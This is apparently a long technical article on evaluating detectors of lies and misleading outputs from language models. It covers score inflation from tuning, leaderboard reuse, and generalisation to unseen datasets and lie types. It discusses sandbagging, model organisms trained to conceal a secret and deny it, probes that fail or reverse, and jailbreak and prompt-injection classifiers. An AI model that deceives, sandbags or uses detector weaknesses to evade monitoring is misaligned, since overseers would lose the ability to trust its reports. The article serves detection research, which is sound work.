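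Finally, a trained classifier or probe may have learned from texts that overlap the suite. If 30 of the suite's 100 texts have near copies in the training data, the classifier might get all 30 right, along with 49 of the other 70. Its accuracy would be 79 percent on the suite but about 70 percent on new texts. Overlap is easy to miss when one benchmark includes texts from another, as HaluBench does with HaluEval QA.

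Detector makers can inflate their results this way in good faith, because every step has a sensible reason and they may not remember how many steps they took. Coding agents make it harder to keep count, since they can now write and test variants while the makers do something else.

### The best of fifty equal variants

A simple calculation shows how much luck can contribute. Suppose the suite has five categories of 20 pairs each, which makes 200 texts, and the makers try 50 variants. All 50 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 0.80, and their mistakes are independent of one another. The standard deviation of each score is

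√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.028

The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the highest-scoring variant is about 0.80 + 2.25 × 0.028 = 0.86. If the makers ran that variant again on 200 new texts, it would score 0.80 on average.

Recall in a single category is measured on only 20 misleading texts. If the true recall is 0.80, a given variant has a 1.2 percent chance (0.80²⁰) of catching all 20, and the chance that at least one of the 50 variants does is 44 percent. On average, the best variant catches 19.4 of the 20, a measured recall of 0.97.

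| Variants tried | Best accuracy on 200 texts | Best recall on 20 misleading texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 300 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The larger figures apply when the makers choose a variant for each category separately. This is easy with a judge that is told which failure to look for, because it has a separate prompt for each category. If the makers pick the best of 50 prompts in each of the five categories, they can expect to report an average recall of 0.97 for a detector whose true recall is 0.80. If they instead pick one variant by its accuracy on the whole suite, the reported accuracy within each category rises by about six points on average, the same as overall. Some categories will still rise much more than that by chance, and people tend to mention those.

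### Variants that are related, and variants that differ

Fifty rewordings of one prompt will mostly fail on the same texts, so choosing the best of them inflates the score less than choosing the best of fifty unrelated detectors. If ρ is the correlation between the mistakes of any two variants, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Suppose any two variants differ in correctness on only about 6 of 200 texts. At an accuracy of 0.80, the correlation is then about 0.9, and the best of 50 would score about 0.82 instead of 0.86, roughly the inflation expected from choosing the best of two or three unrelated detectors.

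Related variants are common in practice. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. They found that the scores of the 50 leading submissions were highly correlated, and attributed this to related classifiers failing on roughly the same photos.

The calculation also assumes that all variants are equally good. If one is much better than the rest, it will usually win on merit, and luck will add little to its score. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the choice of variant greatly affected the score. They built a probe by comparing a model's activations when it played deceptive characters with its activations when it played honest ones, and they decided in advance to read the activations at the middle layer. On Qwen2.5-72B, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.453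 at that layer, slightly worse than guessing. When they searched other layers, they found one where it reached 0.852. They mark this figure as post hoc because they chose the layer after seeing the results.

A difference that large can still be specific to the test material, even though it isn't sampling luck. Al Zami and colleagues tried 1,000 probes with random weights on a dataset in which a model falsely denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. These probes had learned nothing about lying, yet the top 2.5 percent had an AUROC above 0.926. Nearly all the lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge and most of the honest answers aren't, so a probe that happens to respond to the wording of denials does very well. Someone who tried 50 random probes would have about a 72 percent chance of finding at least one above 0.926.

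Choosing among variants can therefore inflate a score in two ways. The winner may suit these particular texts, and its advantage then disappears on new texts from the same source. It may instead suit the source itself, so that the inflation shows up only when the variant is tested on texts from a different source. The figures for the best of 50 variants include only the first effect, so the total inflation can be much larger.

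### When each variant depends on the last score

If the makers fix all their variants before seeing any scores, they can allow for the choice. For k variants and n texts drawn independently from one source, the chance that any of the k accuracies is off by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

For 50 variants scored on 200 texts, all 50 scores are within 0.14 of their true values with 95 percent confidence. With 5,000 variants, the margin grows only to 0.17.

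But detector makers rarely work that way. They look at a score, change the detector and look again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call such choices adaptive. Common examples are adjusting a model's settings, choosing which features to use and deciding when to stop training. The formula no longer applies to adaptive choices, because the later variants depend on the same texts used to score them.

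Blum and Hardt demonstrate the danger with an attack on a leaderboard, a public ranking of entrants by their scores on hidden labels. Without using a detector, the attacker submits random lists of verdicts, keeps the lists that are at least half right, and takes a majority vote of those lists on each text. With 200 texts and 300 random lists, the vote would be right on about 75 percent of the leaderboard's texts and 50 percent of any others. Each kept list matches only about 53 percent of the labels, but the vote combines these small advantages. Submitting the best of the 300 lists would score about 60 percent.

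Nobody would build a real detector this way, but a team that combines its best-scoring prompts in a vote is doing something similar, though milder. The combination's score may be inflated more than any single prompt's score.

#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that gives away less information. Their mechanism, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a margin of 0.05, four submissions might go as follows:

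| Submission | Accuracy on the hidden labels | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The team cannot tell that its second submission did slightly better than its third, so it cannot build on a difference that may be noise. Another version of the Ladder requires a submission to beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between their scores, so the organisers don't have to choose a margin. If exactly one of the two submissions is right on 16 of 200 texts, the new one needs a net gain of more than about four texts.

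The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is enough for a leaderboard. After k submissions scored on n texts, the score shown very likely differs from the best true score by at most an error of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can create an error of order √(k / n), which grows far faster with k.

These guarantees are of little direct use for a small suite. Blum and Hardt's formula requires more than 30,000 texts to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the best score is within 0.10 of the true value after 50 submissions. That is the worst case, and the Ladder does much better in their experiments. Extra accounts also weaken the protection, because the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

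#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues address the more general problem of an analyst checking many findings against the same held-out data. In their method, Thresholdout, a detector's makers can use the training set freely, but only a program can read the held-out texts. When they submit a detector, the program compares its accuracy on the two sets. If the figures are close, the program reports only that. If they are far apart, the detector has overfitted, meaning that it fits the training texts much better than new ones, and the program returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added.

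Most checks therefore reveal almost nothing about the held-out texts. With n held-out texts, Thresholdout can reliably answer a number of checks that grows exponentially with n, provided that the number of times the makers overfit grows no faster than n². The guarantee assumes that all the texts are drawn independently from one source, so it doesn't apply if the source changes.

A second method from the same paper uses a counting argument, which also helps with small suites. Suppose the makers get only ten yes-or-no answers from a set of 200 texts, such as whether accuracy is above 0.80. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so the makers could end up with at most 1,024 different detectors. If 1,024 variants fixed in advance all had a true accuracy of 0.80, the best would score about nine points too high. Ten answers can't inflate the score by more than that on average, however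 the makers use them. Fifty exact scores allow vastly more sequences, so this argument gives no useful limit for them.

For a small category, the makers could set some pairs aside and have a colleague report only whether recall on them is above an agreed level. This works only if the makers haven't read those pairs, because neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout can keep a text useful as a test once someone has written a rule for it.

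### Why reuse did little harm in some large contests

Researchers worried for years that reusing test sets had made published machine learning results meaningless. Two studies from 2019 suggested that reuse had caused little overfitting and that rankings largely held up. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to compare models. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores across Kaggle competitions.

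Blum and Hardt had seen the same thing in the photo-rating contest. Its 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. Kaggle scored them publicly on 3,600 photos and kept 8,400 for the final ranking. If the teams had overfitted to the public photos, their public scores should have been better than their final ones. For the leading 50 submissions, the public scores were slightly worse, by an amount that chance could explain.

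One reason they suggest is that contestants may in effect be running the Ladder themselves, if they use the test set only to check whether a new submission is well above their previous best. The high correlation between leading entries would also have limited how much any of them could gain by luck.

When scores fall on a final test, tuning may not be the cause. Fortune (2020) reported that several programs in a contest to detect deepfakes (synthetic or manipulated videos) scored above 82 percent on the public test and did significantly worse on the private one. But half of the private videos came from the internet, while Facebook had made the public ones for the contest. The programs that led on the public test also tended to lead on the private one, which is more consistent with a change in material than with luck on the public videos.

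There are good reasons to doubt that these findings carry over to small, hand-written categories. If 50 independent variants each have a true accuracy of 0.80, the best of them would score about 1.5 points too high on 3,600 test items. The same selection on 20 misleading texts would inflate recall by 17 points. Kaggle's contestants also saw only a score, whereas the makers of a detector usually have the labels for their own suite and can read every text the detector missed. One or two people may also have written all the texts in a category, and a rule that suits their habits of phrasing can work on every text without detecting anything misleading.

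The findings on rankings are more likely to carry over. If two teams have tuned equally hard on the same suite and one detector is far ahead, it is probably better. But estimating how many misleading omissions will get through requires the recall itself, which even a correct ranking doesn't provide. The order of close competitors also means little. When Blum and Hardt compared the photo contest's top ten public submissions on the private photos, only two differed significantly from the leader.

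### What happened in Aletheia's Quest

Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026, is an example of intensive tuning with current tools. According to the competition's official page, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams produced the datasets, and the final ranking was to use the average AUROC over all the held-out test datasets. Black-box detectors could read conversations and question the suspect model, while white-box detectors could also use its internals.

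Each team could submit once every 30 minutes, which allowed more than 1,300 submissions in four weeks. EleutherAI describes how two of its researchers, using parallel coding agents, produced and tested about 290 detector modules in roughly a month. They did much of this testing on their own collection of datasets. By the end of the second week, after 26 submissions to the leaderboard, they had reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87.

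The public leaderboard used two validation sets, Iris and Notus, each covering three families of suspect models. The figures below are averages over the three families.

| Detector | AUROC on Iris | AUROC on Notus | Balanced accuracy on Iris | Balanced accuracy on Notus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline judge | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
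| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The organisers' baseline judge had a nearly perfect AUROC on Iris and was close to guessing on Notus, so its overall average of 0.758 reflected neither result. Once the ranking switched to AUROC, nearly all the available gains were on Notus, and choosing the variant with the best average largely meant choosing the one that did best on Notus. EleutherAI similarly complains that Iris was too easy and that more datasets like Notus would have better shown how detectors generalise.

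The black-box average rose from 0.758 for the baseline to 0.926, and sampling luck can explain only a small part of that gain. If each of the six combinations of dataset and model family had 400 texts, half of them lies, the standard error of the overall average would be about 0.005 for a detector that scores this well. Picking the best of 50 independent and equally good detectors would then add about 0.01 to the score. Most of the gain was therefore probably real for texts like those in Iris and Notus, but this doesn't show whether it would carry over to other kinds of lie.

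The team found that two submissions with leaderboard scores only a few thousandths apart could behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. It therefore assembled 6,168 examples from 28 sources to test its methods more broadly. This gives some protection against fitting one leaderboard, but if a team uses such a collection to choose between methods, the collection becomes tuning data too.

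#### Good ranking without a good threshold

On Notus, with Nemotron as the suspect model, EleutherAI's black-box detector had an AUROC of 0.923 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.762. It ranked lies above honest answers very well, but its yes-or-no decisions were much less accurate. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold at that AUROC would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.84. On that assumption, a poorly placed threshold lowered balanced accuracy by about eight percentage points.

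The team could have tried to recover those points by adjusting the threshold until the Notus score improved, but a different dataset might have needed another threshold. The 0.762 is therefore a better estimate of how well the detector will make decisions on new material than a score from a threshold fitted to the test texts. It may still be too high, since the team had been tuning on the same leaderboard.

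#### The hidden test

On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI with a rapid series of small improvements, reaching an AUROC of about 0.97 on the white-box leaderboard and 0.95 on the black-box one. When EleutherAI wrote its account, the organisers had not yet announced the results on the hidden test data.

Final results have since come out. Al Zami and colleagues compare their detectors with 30 published entries on the hidden test. They could run their detectors on only eight of its ten datasets, so they recomputed every entry's average over those eight. The best white-box entry had an average AUROC of 0.868.

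This is about 0.10 below the top public score, but how much of the difference comes from tuning is unknown. The two scores may belong to different teams, and the hidden datasets differ from the public ones. On a hidden dataset based on the game Blood on the Clocktower, the best white-box entry reached only 0.610. Even a detector whose makers had never looked at the leaderboard would probably have scored lower on the hidden datasets. To measure the inflation, the organisers would need to score the same detectors on fresh texts made in the same way as Iris and Notus. A drop on those texts would point to tuning on particular examples, and any further drop on the hidden datasets would show the effect of new material.

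In the hidden results, choosing the best white-box entry separately for each of the eight datasets gives an average score of 0.901, compared with 0.868 for the best single entry. Some of the difference must come from detectors that are really better at certain kinds of lie. Some is probably luck, especially on the three datasets with only 26 to 34 lies each.

Al Zami and colleagues avoided such choices in their own entry by fixing the main detector and how they would run it before reading any test data. It averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th of 30. This version left out the reasoning that the suspect model wrote before its reply. One of several alternatives they also report kept that reasoning and used only part of the detector. It averaged 0.799 and would have come third. The difference is too large to be sampling luck, and keeping the reasoning may well be the better method.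 But if they had presented this version as their entry after seeing the scores, they would have been tuning on the final test.

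## Testing on domains and categories the detector has not seen

If a detector's makers finalize it before they open the test set, its score there doesn't reflect tuning on that set. How well the score measures performance on unfamiliar material then depends on how much the test set differs from the main suite. New pairs by the same writers, for example, will share most of the phrasing habits of the old ones.

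Tests on unseen material can be roughly ordered by how much they differ from the data used to tune the detector, from least to most. Suppose a detector's makers tuned it on omission pairs about drug trials, in which one team of writers cut the placebo result from honest answers.

| Test material | Example | What a good score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the same source | The same writers cut the placebo result from answers about other trials | The detector fits only the texts in the suite |
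| New topic | The same writers leave the annual fee out of answers about savings accounts | It depends on the vocabulary of one subject |
| New dataset | Another team writes or collects omission pairs in its own way | It depends on the writers' style, the format or the method of collection |
| New failure category | Answers present a guess as a certainty | It works only on the kind of failure in the suite |
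| New origin of the behaviour | A model trained to promote a drug leaves out the placebo result unprompted | It depends on traces of how the benchmark makers produced the misleading texts |

Testing on new items from the same source is easiest, and it mostly shows how much of a score was due to luck, as in the earlier example of 50 equally good variants. Tests on material less like the benchmark reveal problems that new items from the same source would not, however many were used. A detector may fail one of these tests because of the topic, the format or the kind of misleading output, so developers who want to know the reason also need results from tests closer to the benchmark.

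### A new topic

The hidden-intentions testbed gives each of its ten categories a primary and an alternate topic. In the category for excessive refusal, the model refuses questions about pizza in the primary setting and about plants in the alternate one. Covert advertising changes from Mercedes cars to Lenovo laptops, and insecure code from Python to Java. The change is larger in some categories. Political manipulation goes from right-wing extremism about immigration to left-wing extremism about equality, so the political leaning changes along with the topic.

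Besides the judges, Srivastav and colleagues tested classifiers that work from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text. They trained the classifiers in two ways and tested each version on two sets.

| Training texts | Test texts | What accuracy measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary setting | New texts from the primary setting | Both kinds of error | Very high |
| Primary setting | Normal responses from the alternate setting | Share of honest texts left unflagged | Lower |
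| Primary setting, plus normal responses from the alternate one | New texts from the same mix | Both kinds of error | High |
| Primary setting, plus normal responses from the alternate one | Manipulative responses from the alternate setting | Recall | Very low in most categories |

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that the classifiers memorised surface patterns of the primary setting. That is probably right, but the last test was biased against the classifiers. All their training examples from the alternate setting were normal responses, so they could have learned to treat any recognisable feature of that setting as a sign of honesty. A classifier trained without those examples might have caught more dishonest responses.

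A fairer test would keep the new topic out of training, then score the detector on both misleading texts about that topic and their honest counterparts. Scoring it on only one kind is risky because a detector that flagged everything would get 100 percent on the misleading texts and zero on the honest ones.

Detection held up moderately well for three categories in the last test: simulated consensus, selective personalisation and disinformation. Srivastav and colleagues attribute this to stock phrases in the responses and do not count it as real generalisation. That seems too harsh for simulated consensus, because a phrase such as "most people think" is how the response misleads. Testing the classifier on honest texts that use the same phrase and cite a survey to support it would show whether it responds to more than the wording.

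### A new dataset

The clearest measurement of this step comes from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which studied classifiers that flag malicious prompts. These include jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or document that the model will process. The classifiers check a model's input, whereas detectors of misleading text check its output, but developers of both face the problem of combining many datasets into one benchmark.

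Fomin combined 18 datasets, about 105,000 prompts in all, and merged two of them for testing because they shared the same set-up. The main classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin tested it by a procedure called leave-one-dataset-out:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Score it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been the test set once.

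Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts at random, so the classifier has nearly always trained on other prompts from the same dataset. Its AUROC was 0.996 on that test and 0.997 on the official test splits, which six of the datasets provide. When whole datasets were left out of training, AUROC fell to 0.912. For three other models, the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

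An official test split sounds like independent evidence, but its texts come from the same source as the training texts. In this case it gave no warning at all. The size of the gap also varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy on the official test split | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
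| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little.

#### Recognising the dataset

The mosscap dataset shows how a classifier can do well without detecting attacks. Its prompts are all malicious attempts to extract a secret password, and each comes with the same instruction telling the model to guard the password. If some mosscap prompts are in the training data, a classifier can learn to flag anything that contains the instruction, and so correctly label every mosscap prompt in the test data. It can also learn that anything formatted like a message from the Enron email collection is harmless. Of the 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so for most of them the dataset determines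 the label.

To find out whether this information was available, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1 percent of the time using the probe's activations, and 96.6 percent using a version that splits those activations into many features. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14 percent of the time.

It is harder to show that the detector relied on this information. When Fomin removed 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 16 activation directions that best separated the datasets lowered overall accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that some directions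 help to identify both the dataset and the attack.

Datasets with only one label don't fully explain the gap either, because it still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt in reasonable proportions. In a benchmark made of pairs, every source supplies equal numbers of honest and misleading texts. This avoids the crudest form of the shortcut, but the benchmark's makers still need to test with one source left out at a time.

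The 0.912 comes from ranking the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers together, so it can fall merely because one classifier gives higher scores than another across the board, even if each ranks its own texts well.

#### One left-out dataset is not enough

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. When each of the six was held out in turn, recall was 99, 91, 79, 71, 56 and 43 percent. A team that held out only one could have judged the detector nearly perfect or not worth keeping, depending on which one it chose. Most of these datasets hold at least a thousand prompts, and the differences in recall between them are far larger than the sampling error within any one. The number of sources therefore matters more than the number of texts when estimating performance on an unfamiliar source.

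The results did not carry over between models either. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 percent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools. The same procedure applied to the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

Fomin also left out whole categories of attack, which lowered AUROC by another 2.8 points. Accuracy fell most for direct requests for harmful content, from 71.1 to 44.6 percent. The two datasets in that category are similar, so when only one was left out, the classifier could still learn from the other. Leaving out the whole category instead of one dataset lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point for jailbreaks and 0.7 points for hidden instructions, so a new dataset in a familiar category can be nearly as hard to classify as a new category.

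### A new failure category

Hopkins and colleagues trained their lie detectors on half of their lie types and tested them on the other half. The detectors were Gemma 3 models that read a transcript and answered a question such as "Did you lie?" with A or B. Each training run used about 5,000 examples, half of them lies.

AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types, barely above what the same models scored with a prompt and no training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mix of lie types closed the gap between the types used in training and the others. Larger models often did better with a prompt alone. Qwen3-235B, for instance, reached 0.98 to 0.99.

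Detectors transferred better between some types of lie than others. Those trained on one form of sycophancy did reasonably well on other forms. Training on cases where the model falsely denied being able to work with ASCII helped detectors catch it hiding its strength in chess games. But detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose or denies an ability it has. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories did. Their lie types also differ in format, from chess positions to conversations with a press officer, so the change in format may explain some of the failures on new categories.

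They suggest three explanations:

- **The model may be unable to see why it gave an answer.** In one setting, worked examples teach the model that a star marks the right option. It then picks a starred wrong option and justifies the choice without mentioning the star. Perhaps it is hiding the reason, or perhaps whatever produces the justification has no access to the reason. In the second case, training it to report the lie asks for information it doesn't have.
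- **Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes.** A model that is unsure of an answer may switch because the question's framing tips the balance, without any attempt to mislead. A detector trained on such cases learns to spot agreement with the user.
- **The context may change what the model believes.** If the drug company's spokesperson described earlier believes its own story while it plays the part, the label is wrong, and the detector learns to spot the change of role.

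Two findings fit the first explanation. Models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves, and some detectors missed unfaithful explanations even after training on them. But models could also have done worse on questions about themselves because they were playing a role and avoided breaking character.

The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If the first is right, a separate model reading the transcript should do better than the one that wrote it. The other two concern the labels, and a better detector wouldn't fix label problems. Hopkins and colleagues did not run experiments to tell the three explanations apart.

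#### Training for honesty in general

An earlier Anthropic study, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), had a somewhat better result with a different kind of training. The researchers used no labelled examples from the five settings they tested. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user hints at a harmful purpose. In another, a model follows an encrypted instruction and denies that there is one.

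The researchers trained the models on unrelated conversations in which an AI admits to dishonesty. In one, the AI has instructions to play down safety problems with cars, and it tells a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal. When the driver asks whether that advice was honest, the AI admits it was not. After this training, the researchers showed the models transcripts from the five settings and asked whether they contained falsehoods. Mean AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for a plain prompt without this training.

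This 0.88 is not directly comparable with the 0.70 to 0.75 of Hopkins and colleagues, because the models and the lies were different. The gains over a plain prompt are easier to compare. Wang and colleagues found a gain of 0.06, and Hopkins and colleagues found almost none. The 0.06 may be slightly too high, because this technique was the best of many that Wang and colleagues compared on the same five settings. Some of the training conversations also resemble one of those settings, in which a system prompt gives the model a role and a reason to lie.

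General honesty training may still transfer better than training on labelled lies, because a model that practises admitting falsehoods has less opportunity to learn the surface form of a particular test. Researchers could check this by training separate copies of the same model with each method and testing both on the same unseen lie types.

Wang and colleagues also found an internal feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to correct multiple-choice answers. A detector built on it made no mistakes in the setting with harmful multiple-choice questions, but it would presumably be useless where there are no options to choose from.

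### A new origin of the behaviour

Most tests of lie detectors use models whose prompts tell or pressure them to lie. The lies people worry about most may come from training rather than the prompt. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared the two kinds of lie.

For prompted lies, they asked models trivia questions under 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. For trained lies, they built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to show some behaviour so that researchers can study it. They wrote a prompt describing a secret, collected the model's answers under that prompt, edited them lightly, and then trained the model on them with the prompt removed. One of these models treats its user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender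 when asked.

They tested three detectors that work from the model's activations or from the probabilities it gives to its answers:

- The Apollo probe reads activations during the reply. Its training data are factual statements under honest and deceptive instructions.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at the yes or no.
- The Unrelated Questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the reply, and looks for a pattern in how likely the model is to say yes.

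Cooney and colleagues chose these detectors' settings using prompted lies, with different prompts and questions from those in the test. They then retrained each detector for every model organism, so an outdated detector can't explain the results. The figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
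|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC equalled the Did-You-Lie probe's. Much of its shortfall in balanced accuracy therefore seems to come from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1 percent of ordinary replies. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold at an AUROC of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe nearly reached that level, while the Apollo probe fell 16 points short. A better threshold would help the Apollo probe, but not enough to make it reliable.

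#### Separating the origin from the kind of lie

The trained models lie for a different reason and about different things, such as their own secrets instead of trivia. To separate the two changes, Cooney and colleagues used a prompt alone to recreate the behaviour of the models with a secret about the user's gender.

The Apollo and Unrelated Questions detectors were close to chance even on this prompted version, so the new kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on it, so training probably caused its drop. Without this control, all three failures could easily have been blamed on training. The control covers only one of the three families of trained models, so the explanation may differ for the others.

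#### The judge that reads the reasoning

A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro acting as a judge, did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. It read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

Part of this success comes from how Cooney and colleagues built the test. They needed evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said, so they kept only replies whose reasoning showed a clear sign of that belief. In one of these, the model reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny it. The judge could read such passages, which makes this an easy test for it. The 0.82 therefore gives little idea of how the judge would do on a model whose reasoning does not reveal the lie.

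Even these trained models may resemble prompted ones more than real cases would, because their training data came from prompted answers. A probe could respond differently to lying that emerged as a side effect of ordinary training, but nobody has a collection of confirmed examples to test this on.

### Probes that reverse

When a detector fails on new material, its AUROC usually falls towards 0.5, which is chance, but some probes fall below it. After Aletheia's Quest, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on its wider collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on at least one dataset but was significantly below chance on at least one other, where it tended to give lies lower scores than honest answers.

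Chance could account for some of these reversals. If a result counts as a reversal when it falls in the lowest 2.5 percent of what guessing produces, a probe with no skill would have about an even chance of at least one reversal across 28 datasets. Testing the probe on new texts from the same datasets would show which reversals are real.

A real reversal could also have a simple cause. The probe in EleutherAI's final entry came from cases in which the model was instructed to lie. Lying and obeying coincided in those cases, so the probe could have learned to detect obedience. Such a probe would give a low score to a lie told against instructions to be honest. EleutherAI offers a similar but more general interpretation, that the probes pick up real signals whose meaning changes with the context.

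An average AUROC can make a detector look weak but harmless when it ranks texts backwards on some datasets. A probe that scores 0.90 on one dataset and 0.30 on another averages 0.60, but on the second it would usually rate honest texts as more suspicious than misleading ones. Inverting its scores would raise the 0.30 to 0.70 but lower the 0.90 to 0.10, so inverting helps only someone who already knows which kind of material they have. EleutherAI used its probe only for transcripts with tool use in which the judge had found no factual claims to check.

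### How to read a drop

When a detector scores lower on held-out material, tuning is only one possible cause. The new texts may be harder, more of their labels may be wrong, or the original score may have been wrong. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work behind the Apollo probe, they found an error in how the published code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive replies caught at a 1 percent false positive rate from at least 96 percent to 73 percent, without any new material.

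The most useful check is to run an untuned baseline on both sets. This could be a judge with a plain prompt that the makers wrote before seeing any results and never changed. Suppose it gives these AUROCs:

| | Main suite | New dataset | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned detector | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Untuned baseline | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

Nobody tuned the baseline to the main suite, so its 4-point drop estimates how much harder the new dataset is. If the added difficulty affects both detectors equally, it explains 4 of the 23 points the tuned detector lost and leaves 19 unexplained. The tuned detector led the baseline by 17 points on the main suite but trails it by 2 on the new dataset, so tuning brought no visible benefit there.

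The assumption that difficulty affects both alike is only approximate. Wrong labels, for example, cost a good detector more points than a mediocre one. If a share e of the labels in a balanced set are wrong at random, then:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Suppose the labels in the main suite are all correct and 7 percent of those in the new dataset are wrong. That alone would lower the baseline from 0.78 to 0.74 and the tuned detector from 0.95 to about 0.89. Label errors would then explain about 6 of the 23 points and leave 17. If difficulty instead brought the scores of honest and misleading texts closer together by the same amount for both detectors, it would explain only 1 or 2 points, because the tuned detector's scores for the two groups are far enough apart that they would still overlap little. The unexplained part is between 17 and 22 points in all these cases,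 so the conclusion does not depend much on the assumption, though it would if the baseline had dropped by 15 points.

Testing on new items from the same source can divide the unexplained part further. If the tuned detector gets 0.89 on them and the baseline stays at 0.78, then 6 of the 19 points come from fitting the particular texts in the suite and the other 13 from fitting something about their source. The makers could remove the first problem by writing more pairs in the same way, but they need pairs from other sources to remove the second.

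For a fair comparison, the baseline should receive the same information as the detector, such as the trial report. If the makers chose it from several prompts because it did well on the main suite, they have tuned it too, and its drop will overstate the difficulty of the new texts. The baseline must also score well enough on the main suite that its score can drop. A baseline at 0.52 can hardly fall further, however hard the new texts are.

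Small held-out sets make the results noisier. With 50 pairs, an AUROC of 0.72 has a margin of error of about ±0.10. Since both detectors score the same texts, the makers can use the bootstrap described earlier to get an interval for the 19-point difference between the two drops.

If the baseline also falls sharply, people should reread a sample of the new texts without seeing their labels. If they often disagree with the labels, the labels are probably wrong. If they agree but find the decisions difficult, the texts are probably harder.

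### When a held-out set is used up

A held-out set is used up once the makers have tuned the detector in response to results on it. The score remains valid for the version tested, but any later version needs fresh material. Makers who report the score without changing the detector have not used up the set for that detector. But if they would have kept working on the detector after a worse score, they have tested until they got a result they liked.

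A held-out dataset can stop being a fair test after a single score if that score is used to choose between alternatives. When comparing several models, Fomin chose which layer of activations to use for each model by accuracy on the left-out datasets, which probably made those results slightly too good. Leaving out one dataset at a time does not prevent this. Developers who see the results, redesign the detector and repeat the procedure have tuned on every dataset in the rotation, so they should keep one or two sources out of it altogether.

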